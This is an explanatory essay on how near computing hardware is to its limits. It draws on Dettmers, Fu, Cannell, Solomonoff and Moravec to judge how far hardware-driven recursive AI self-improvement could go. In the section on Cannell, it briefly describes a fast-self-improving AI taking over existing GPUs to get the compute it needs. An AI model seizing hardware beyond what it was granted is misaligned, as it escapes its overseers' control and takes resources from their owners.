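# How close computing hardware is to its practical limits, and what that means for recursive self-improvement

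## What the question asks and how hardware is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, spells out what Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research than itself.

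Hardware enters the argument because every AI system runs on it. With better chips the same model runs faster or in more copies, and a developer can train a larger model for the same money. If AI systems then design better chips, the loop closes: AI designs better hardware, the hardware runs better or faster AI, and that AI designs better hardware again. (Better software and more chip factories can feed loops of the same kind.)

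How far such a loop can go depends on whether the limits on chip performance are a little above today's level or many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, argue that if AI is already close to its limits, the remaining gains are small, and that if the limits are very high, both the final level of capability and the fastest pace of progress could be extreme. Growth can look explosive for a long time and still flatten as it nears a limit.

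Some people think hardware is already near its practical maximum, which would stop the hardware loop early. Others think there is a lot of room for improvement and expect AI to use it quickly. A third group agrees that the room exists but expects progress to be slow because it depends on factories, power supplies and experiments. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, to analysts who expected stalled progress in processors to hold AI back. Fu argued that AI developers leave most of their current chips' computing power unused, which is a claim about software as much as hardware.

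Knowing how close hardware is to its limits would not by itself tell us how far or how fast AI could improve itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the possibility that AI systems could improve dramatically through better software on existing chips, although sceptics of an intelligence explosion often base their case on hardware. Even if hardware has plenty of room to improve, Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

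### Three ceilings

Much of the disagreement about the limits of hardware arises because people mean different limits. The highest is the physical limit, which is set by the laws of physics. For ordinary computing, this is the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that computing at this limit would be about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than current chips.

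The limit for CMOS, the silicon transistor technology used in almost all processors, is well below that. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled the energy these chips use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. Their median estimate is that CMOS chips could reach about 200 times the energy efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 AI processor, on 16-bit calculations. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. A claim that chips can improve by a factor of 200 and a claim that they can improve by a factor of a million can both be right, because they may refer to different limits.

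The practical maximum, the best performance that companies can manufacture, power, cool and pay for, is the lowest of the limits and the most likely to move. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gave 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling a processor with air. NVIDIA now sells an air-cooled version of its H200 processor rated at up to 600 watts. The comparison is loose because the newer figure covers a whole card, including its memory, but the limit that the committee called physical was largely an engineering limit.

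A component can improve every year and still cost more per unit of what it does. AI processors, for example, depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make and package.

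### The measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s counts how many a chip performs each second. Chipmakers quote the peak rate, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real program uses, which can be very low. FLOP/J, floating-point operations per joule, measures energy efficiency, and price-performance measures the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys. All of these depend on numeric precision, the number of bits in each number, because a 4-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry than a 16-bit one.

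Memory and networks have their own measures. Capacity is how much data a device holds, bandwidth is how much data moves per second, and latency is the delay before data starts to arrive. A lorry full of hard disks has very high bandwidth, but its latency is also very high because no data arrives until the lorry does.

Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity do not rise together. Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA's 2025 processor, performs 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision and has 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists its 2026 successor, Rubin, at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for running models, with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and the same 288 gigabytes of memory. Arithmetic speed more than tripled and bandwidth nearly tripled, but memory capacity did not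 change, so the new chip cannot hold a larger model than the old one.

A chip's FLOP/s depends on the number format it uses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Blackwell Ultra is up to 50% faster than earlier Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers, but slower with 8-bit integers and with the 64-bit numbers that many physical simulations need.

### How the parts share the work of one token

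A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, and then produces its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, but decode mostly does not, because of how the parts of the machine divide the work.

A transistor is an electrical switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, and many gates make a circuit that multiplies two numbers. In the model by Ho and colleagues, one floating-point operation takes 30 to 3,000 switchings. A processor contains many of these circuits side by side. The memory holds a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training, and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. To produce a token, the processor fetches the parameters from memory and uses each in about two operations,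 then fetches them all again for the next token. When a model is spread over several chips, a network carries partial results between them.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, turned this into a simple formula. For a model on one chip, with short texts,

time per token = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ FLOP/s).

When a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each runs on a single H200, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory to produce each token for one user. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, so the reading takes 14.6 milliseconds. The chip's 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the 140 billion operations for that token take 0.07 milliseconds. (NVIDIA's specifications give nearly 4 × 10¹⁵, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros.) The arithmetic circuits are therefore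 idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would halve the user's wait for each token, while doubling its FLOP/s would not shorten it.

Companies use the idle circuits by serving many users at once, because a parameter, once fetched, can be used for all of them. By Erdil's formula, the H200 could serve about 200 users at once before the arithmetic took longer than the memory reads. More FLOP/s therefore makes tokens cheaper for the company but doesn't deliver them faster to any one user. Sharing the chip helps less with long texts, since each user has a separate cache to read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes that part of the work as limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the chip.

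The other way to speed up is to split the model over more chips, so that each reads only part of the parameters. Speed then also depends on the network between the chips. A typical model runs its layers one after another (80 in a 70-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2). In Erdil's account, each layer needs four exchanges between the chips, with a delay of about a millionth of a second for every hop. Putting those values into his formula gives the following times for one token.

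| Number of chips | Reading parameters (ms) | Network delay (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The best number of chips is about 13. Beyond that, extra chips slow decoding, and only a shorter delay would change this. Extra network bandwidth would do little because the messages in decode are frequent and small, as Ma and Patterson observe. Erdil calls this version of the model crude, but the fastest commercial services he compared it with ran within about a factor of two of its predictions.

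Real machines add delays the formula leaves out. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a model of about 7 billion parameters serving a single user on several NVIDIA processors. The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the smaller L4, but it was only about four times faster, taking 14.8 milliseconds per token where the L4 took 62.3. The L4 reached at least 80% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%.

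Chen attributes the gap between measured speed and the memory limit to the time the host computer takes to launch the many small jobs needed for each token. That time is fixed, so it matters more as memory gets faster. When he had the chip replay the whole sequence as one job, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%, which fits his explanation because the H100 has faster memory. But the H100 still took about three times as long as its memory alone would require, so launch delays can hardly be the only cause.

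### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

Three regularities shaped expectations about computer progress, and people often call all of them Moore's law. Moore's law itself concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) stresses that the law is an empirical observation about the economics of chip production and has nothing to do with physical limits. It also doesn't describe how fast chips run. Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, although each joins two pieces of silicon, whereas Moore counted the components on a single piece.

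The speed came from Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, typically about 1.4 in each generation of chips. The area halves, so twice as many transistors fit, and each switches 1.4 times faster. The energy of one switching is proportional to the capacitance (the charge that a wire or gate stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of 1.4³, to roughly 36% of its old value. Because each transistor also switches more often, its power falls only by half. The chip has twice as many transistors, so a chip of the same size gives off no more heat than before. For decades, each new generation therefore brought more transistors and a faster clock (the signal that paces a processor's steps) without increasing the chip's power.

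It ended because transistors are imperfect switches. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and at room temperature some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross it even when the switch is off. The National Research Council explains that this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage, which sets the barrier's height. Leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but each generation of chips lowered them. By the early 2000s, in chips labelled 90 nanometres, leakage had become a noticeable part of power use, and designers almost stopped lowering the voltage. Colder chips would leak less, but the Council's committee judged that the cost of refrigeration usually outweighs the gain.

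If the voltage stays fixed, making transistors 1.4 times smaller in each dimension only reduces the energy per switch to about 71% of what it was. The same chip area then draws twice the power when it holds twice as many transistors running 1.4 times faster.

Designers had also been raising clock speeds by doing less work in each tick. At the end of the 1980s, a tick lasted as long as 60 to 90 standard gate delays; by 2003–2004, it lasted 12 to 25. This method used a lot of energy. With manufacturing technology held equal, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than its older i486 but consumed 23 times the power. By then, processors were approaching the limits of air cooling, and shortening the tick no longer improved performance much. Clock speeds had risen steeply through the 1990s, but they stalled in the mid-2000s.

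Chip makers use the additional transistors to fit more processors on each chip. This raises total FLOP/s, but it helps only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Generating a language model's answer is hard to split this way because each token depends on the ones before it.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors alike, a trend now called Koomey's law. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he reports that the doubling time after 2000 was 2.6 years and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found a doubling every 2.29 years for the most efficient supercomputers from 2008 to 2023. Energy efficiency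 thus kept growing exponentially long after clock speeds stopped rising.

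## The case that hardware is close to its practical maximum

Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues bluntly that chips have little room left to improve. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he writes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do everything humans can) treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that it is a physical process. Dettmers made his name with methods for storing a model's parameters in fewer bits. He left that field in August 2024, partly because its returns were diminishing, according to his *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026).

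Part of his conclusion has little to do with chips. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he expects little from robots because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. His argument about hardware doesn't depend on either claim.

### Dettmers' argument

Dettmers begins with the limits on moving data. A circuit can only work on numbers that have reached it, and shrinking transistors improves arithmetic much faster than it improves data movement. His example is the cache, the fast memory on the processor itself. Its several levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to travel. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. An engineer could easily fit circuits for 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply them with data fast enough.

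This agrees with the H200 example, where a single user left the arithmetic circuits almost entirely idle. Dettmers also says that movement scales with the square of the distance, which is too strong as a general rule. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire grows in proportion to the wire's length, and the delay grows with the square of the length only if designers leave out the amplifiers they normally place along long wires. Memory can also be a bottleneck while still improving, as Rubin's gain in bandwidth shows.

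His next claim is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Resources interfere with each other as they accumulate, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each equal step forward takes several times more resources than the last. He points to particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out. The claim fits the scaling laws in AI, which are measured relations between a model's performance and the computation used to train it.

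For years, in Dettmers' account, better chips hid this cost. The computation a developer can buy in a given time is

computation = spending on hardware × price-performance.

Suppose each improvement in a model takes ten times the computation of the last. The developer pays the same each time if price-performance also rises tenfold, but if chips have stopped improving, the next improvement costs ten times as much and the one after that a hundred times as much. Dettmers therefore predicted that scaling would become physically infeasible in one or two years.

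So a great deal depends on whether chips really have stopped improving. Dettmers writes that GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of processor that runs most AI) reached their best price-performance around 2018. Since then, he says, the gains have come from features that a designer can add only once:

- 16-bit numbers
- Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time
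- HBM
- a unit that moves blocks of data around the chip in the background
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles arithmetic speed, but a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. Dettmers thinks his research has already identified the best formats, and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

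Dettmers gives no price figures for the 2018 peak, and his list doesn't fit the history neatly, because NVIDIA had introduced three of the features by then. Its P100 of 2016 had HBM and fast 16-bit arithmetic, and its V100 of 2017 had Tensor Cores. Engineers can rarely make the same improvement twice, so a long period of steady progress would also look like a list of one-off features. The list is evidence of a limit only if few improvements are left. Dettmers relies on his own judgement for this, and thinks that only better HBM and better packaging (joining several pieces of silicon into one processor) remain. A reader commenting on the essay objected that it ignores analog devices such as memristors, which can store a number and multiply by it in the same place.

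Rubin's 4-bit speed per processor is more than three times Blackwell Ultra's, without a smaller number format. This is some evidence against his claim, but it doesn't test it directly, because the claim is about performance per dollar.

Dettmers expects the last gains to come from the rack, a cabinet in which dozens of processors share fast connections. The main problem there is moving each user's cache of intermediate results between processors efficiently. He thinks there is essentially one best design, which the large AI companies are all approaching, and that these gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

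He concludes that a superintelligent AI could not set off runaway improvement, because it would face the same rising costs as human engineers and would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier. He also says that it would not speed up the development, manufacture or testing of HBM. This last claim is the weakest part of the essay, because he doesn't explain which of those steps a more capable engineer could not speed up, or why.

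### Fu's reply: unused capacity

Dan Fu replied within days. According to Together AI's summary, Fu points out that large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and that inference, or running a finished model, often uses less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to bring the next tenfold gain in performance.

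Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculated a much higher utilisation than Fu for the same DeepSeek run, about 37%. Numeric precision may explain the gap. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process at twice the peak speed of 16-bit numbers. If the 37% is measured against the 16-bit peak, it equals about 19% of the 8-bit peak, close to Fu's figure.

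The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI was using about 11% of the computing capacity of some 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that most competitors found it difficult to pass 40%. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43–46%. Some of the loss is hard to avoid with software, because chips also sit idle while researchers study one result and decide what to try next.

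If good engineering reaches a little over 40%, a developer at 20% can roughly double its useful computation. Training with 4-bit numbers could double it again. Fu was counting on this gain when few developers could train that way reliably. By June 2026, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reported that NVIDIA's 4-bit format supported training at close to 16-bit accuracy. A feature that Dettmers had listed as exhausted was therefore still yielding gains after he wrote. But the two doublings together give a factor of about four, which is less than an order of magnitude.

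Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects much more. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, he argues that companies that design the model, its low-level software and the chip together can compound a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take almost seven doublings.

The low utilization figures for inference are weaker evidence of spare capacity, because decode mostly waits for memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a more accurate measure of decode. For inference, Fu's evidence partly supports Dettmers, whose point about data movement implies that arithmetic circuits will sit idle.

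Software can still greatly increase the output of existing hardware during inference. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold rise in output per AMD MI355X processor running DeepSeek-V4-Pro over 26 days, with no change in hardware. Most of that gain probably reflects how badly the first version ran. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Dettmers' description of efficient inference as a largely solved problem. Engineers may know the solution in principle but still have to work it out again for each new model and chip.

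Fu also argues that published models lag behind the newest hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had not yet affected published models. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* describes one reason for such a lag. The first batch of a new chip is too small to serve a very large model to all of a company's users, so it makes sense to train the next model on that batch and serve that model once enough chips are in place.

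These points weaken Dettmers' inference that AI will stall if chips do. Developers could get several times more computation from the chips they own, and models could keep improving for some time even if NVIDIA never designed another processor. But Fu does not address the claim that price-performance has peaked. Higher utilisation is also a one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Larger clusters cost more money, as he predicted.

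The two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that largely determine utilisation. If so, AI can recover some of the unused capacity itself, a self-improvement loop that needs no new chips.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

Dettmers also claims that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support two larger brains. He says digital computing is close to "the same limits", but a limit on digestion is weak evidence about the limits of chips. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPU programming and AI, compared brains and computers more carefully in *Brain Efficiency* (2022).

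He was answering people who expect a sudden intelligence explosion, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware as efficient as the brain could still improve by almost six orders of magnitude, and AI might make that improvement quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, a machine that matched its efficiency would have little room left for hardware improvement.

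Cannell first argues that the Landauer limit is too low to be useful, because it applies only to a switch that is infinitely slow or gives the wrong result half the time. A reliable switch needs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, more than fifty times the limit. He estimates that a wire needs roughly that amount for every nanometre a bit travels, or about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, which fits measurements of real chips. The brain's wiring, with each connection carrying about 10 bits per second, would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

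The synapses, where neurons connect, need about as much power again. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as a multiplication with 8-bit precision, carried out by a flow of charged particles. Because of random noise, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, and 8 bits take about 100,000. At 10¹⁴ signals per second and a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, the total is about 0.2 watts, and Cannell allows a range from 0.1 to 1. Since the whole brain runs on about 10 watts, he estimates that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for its size. By similar reasoning, he estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their limit.

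In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell explained that his limit covers only conventional computers, which erase bits. Reversible computers could exceed that limit, but he doubts they will ever be practical at room temperature. Another participant objected that "near thermodynamic limits" then meant near the limit unless a person or an AI makes progress on reversible computing. That is a large exception in an argument about what a superintelligent AI could do. Still, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* found the appeal to reversible computing unconvincing and asked for someone to engage with the technical estimates.

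The physicist David Wolpert took a different view of neurons two years before Cannell's essay. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he observed that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limit of efficiency. The two views differ partly because Cannell takes the length of the brain's wiring as given and compares the neuron's energy use with the least that any ordinary wire would need to do the same job.

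Cannell's figure for synapses also depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption. He chose it partly because research at the time suggested that neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. The training results from Huang and colleagues suggest that much of the arithmetic can use 4 bits, and by his rule a 4-bit multiplication needs about 250 times fewer particles than an 8-bit one. The comparison is rough because the 4-bit format also relies on scaling factors, and the wiring would still use energy. But the minimum for the synapses could be far lower than he thought.

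One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that energy is not the most important constraint. A brain is limited to about 10 watts, whereas a data centre can draw 100 megawatts if its owner pays for the power. Chips could therefore have little room left to become more efficient while AI developers still had plenty of room to use more computation, and I. J. Good's machine would not need to be as energy-efficient as a brain to design its successor.

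Cannell considered the supply of computation separately in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He wrote that new GPUs take months or years to arrive, so an AI that improved itself within days would have to take over existing ones. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP per day. He also estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and each level beyond that perhaps ten times more. At the high end of this range, a week of computation on all of those GPUs would not quite be enough to train the first level above human.

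That constraint has loosened as companies have bought more chips. If xAI's 500,000 GPUs each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure Cannell used, even at 11% utilisation they perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day. At that rate, they could reach his low estimate of the compute needed for human-level training in about five hours, and his high estimate in three weeks.

### The forecasts so far

Dettmers had already predicted, in a comment written no later than 2021 on an older essay, that chips would reach hard limits such as heat and the speed of light within a couple of years. He thought two further orders of magnitude were realistic and anything more was wishful thinking. He also said that AI models would not improve much further.

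Measured by headline speed, chips have already improved by the two orders of magnitude in his estimate. NVIDIA's A100 processor of 2020 performed about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and Rubin's headline figure is about 160 times higher, at 50 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. But much of the increase comes from the lower precision, and at a fixed precision the gain is far smaller. His estimate of the remaining room could still turn out to be about right, although chips did not reach their limit within a couple of years.

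His prediction about models was wrong. By January 2026 Dettmers was advising people to have AI agents write more than 90% of their code and text, and he disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. A likely reason for the error is that his analysis, as a reader quoted in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* had argued, made more sense for simulating a human brain in detail than for AGI, which might need much less computation.

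It is too early to judge the newer forecasts. One or two more years of scaling from December 2025 would end between December 2026 and December 2027, and the rack-level gains are also forecast to last until 2027. Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but AI models improved markedly during 2026.

Some evidence supports his doubts about scaling. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, notes that OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, openly discussed how hard it was to train, and shut it down by July. This is one case, and OpenAI may have withdrawn the model because it was expensive to run. Meanwhile, developers kept improving their models by other means, such as training them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

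Continued AI progress is therefore poor evidence of whether chips are improving. Models can improve because developers spend more, use their chips better or find better training methods, even if the chips' price-performance stays flat. Chips can also improve while models stall.

The two sides disagree less about the chips themselves than their conclusions suggest. Dettmers' older estimate was that chips had two orders of magnitude of improvement left, and Cannell's was one to two. Davidson and colleagues, who think AI could advance very far, also expect only about two from the current type of chip. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years, as it has in recent decades, two orders of magnitude would take 15 to 17 years.

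The larger disagreement is about software. Davidson and colleagues think better software could raise effective compute (physical computation multiplied by software efficiency) by about twelve orders of magnitude. Cannell considers a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude unlikely, because evolution repeatedly arrived at similar brain designs and AI researchers have since arrived at much the same ones.

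## The case that much room remains and AI can use it quickly

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to come from machines that were good at designing machines. He treated hardware mainly as a question of cost, and his argument did not depend on chips improving forever. Later writers gave faster hardware a much larger role, which is why the limits of chips matter to the debate.

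### Good's estimate of the cost

Good expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, which he put at roughly a million times faster than the brain. (Commercial processors first reached that speed in 2000.) He doubted that speed would be enough because, by his count, the cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, far more parallelism than the computers of his day could manage. He therefore assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "ultraparallel", a vast network of artificial neurons, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters.

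At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion. He also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

If Good was right about the factor of two, an explosion could begin with very little improvement in hardware. The two orders of magnitude that Dettmers once allowed would be far more than needed to pass human level. But Good offered no evidence for it. He also declined to guess how later machines would work, so his paper leaves open how far or how fast hardware would improve after the first machine.

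### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, tried to work out the pace in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and that the first doubling of chip speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Each doubling uses up half of the time left before the four-year mark:

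2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

At that point, the speed has no upper bound.

| Doublings completed | Time taken by the latest doubling | Total time | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 8 | 6 days | 3.98 years | 256 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | about 1 million times |

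Eight doublings slightly exceed the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS, and twenty roughly cover the distance to the Landauer limit. In this model, the chips would reach those two limits within a week of each other. A higher limit would therefore let the speed-up go further but barely delay its end. The model also assumes that AI could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, the time the table gives for the twentieth doubling.

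Solomonoff's own model is less tidy and includes money. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. *R* is annual spending on artificial researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

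d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*.

Spending adds researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. A larger research community in turn brings down the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff set the constant at 0.173 so that a community of the original size would double price-performance every four years.

He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that forty years later 10,000 of them would cost 100 million dollars. If society then spent ten million dollars a year on them, *R* would be 0.1, and by his calculation the community would become infinitely large after about 11 years. This would take 4.6 years with ten times the spending and 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

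Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equations, that requires price-performance to rise about 8,700 times. If it stopped at 200 times its starting value, the community would still grow a hundredfold in about 14.5 years, because the same budget would keep buying researchers at the lowest price reached. (The 200 is borrowed from the CMOS figure, which is for energy efficiency rather than price.) If machines wore out after five years, the community would level off at about that size. So a fairly low limit on chip improvement doesn't rule out an enormous artificial workforce, as long as there is enough money and electricity to run it.

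Solomonoff acknowledged that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but for anything beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

### How small the gains can be

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined how much of this case depends on exponential progress. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge because the gains from different innovations multiply. A better algorithm might halve the work, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new circuit technology might double the number of gates.

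This is much like Dettmers' list of features that a designer can add only once. Dettmers takes his list as a sign that designers are running out of such features, whereas Moravec assumed that they would keep finding new ones.

Moravec called his own assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But his equations still reached a singularity, the point at which they give infinite speed, when he assumed only that total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. This would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. When he assumed that total computing power was merely proportional to knowledge, he got ordinary exponential growth.

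Ord restates the result in terms of generations of machines. Suppose the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, so the second is 4 times as fast and the third 9 times. If the first takes two years to do its work, the second takes six months, the third takes less than three months, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. The gains needed become very small, with the 101st generation only 2% faster than the 100th. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast as the first, the 101st is 1% faster than the 100th, and there is no singularity because the total time grows without limit.

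The dividing line is barely above that 1% case. Moravec (2003) found something similar in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where *x* grows at a rate equal to *x* raised to a power. With a power of 2, the singularity comes at time 1, in units set by the initial growth rate, and with a power of 1.01, it comes at time 100. It disappears only at a power of 1 or below.

However, smaller gains per generation mean more generations. In the *n*² series, a millionfold speed-up takes 1,000 generations, and the last would have about a minute to do its work. Moravec showed that the mathematics works even with slow progress per generation, but not that engineers could produce a thousand generations of chips.

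The case for rapid growth doesn't require capability to become infinite. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* observed that a "simple resistive term", such as glitches or power failures, is enough to remove a singularity from the equations. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. The equations could still describe AI progress well for a time, and if the ceiling is very high, most of the growth could happen in that time.

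### Speed and intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated two ideas that the earlier writers had treated as one. He called the process in Solomonoff's model a "speed explosion" and pointed out that either this or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other. In an example that combines the two, a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After twenty generations, its descendants would be a million times as fast but less than seven times as intelligent, so most of the change would come from hardware.

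Chalmers accepted that physics would eventually stop a series of ever more intelligent machines, but he thought it unlikely that human thought was anywhere near the physical limits, partly because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached them. Cannell's argument that the brain is near its limit only partly conflicts with this, because it concerns energy use. Neurons are very slow compared with transistors, so a machine could think much faster than a brain even if it used more energy for each operation.

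*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes an argument it attributes to Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge. They argued that processing power beyond the brain's would become cheap within several decades and that suitable software would follow within another two, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Chalmers was more sceptical of using hardware to predict dates. He thought software was the main bottleneck, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

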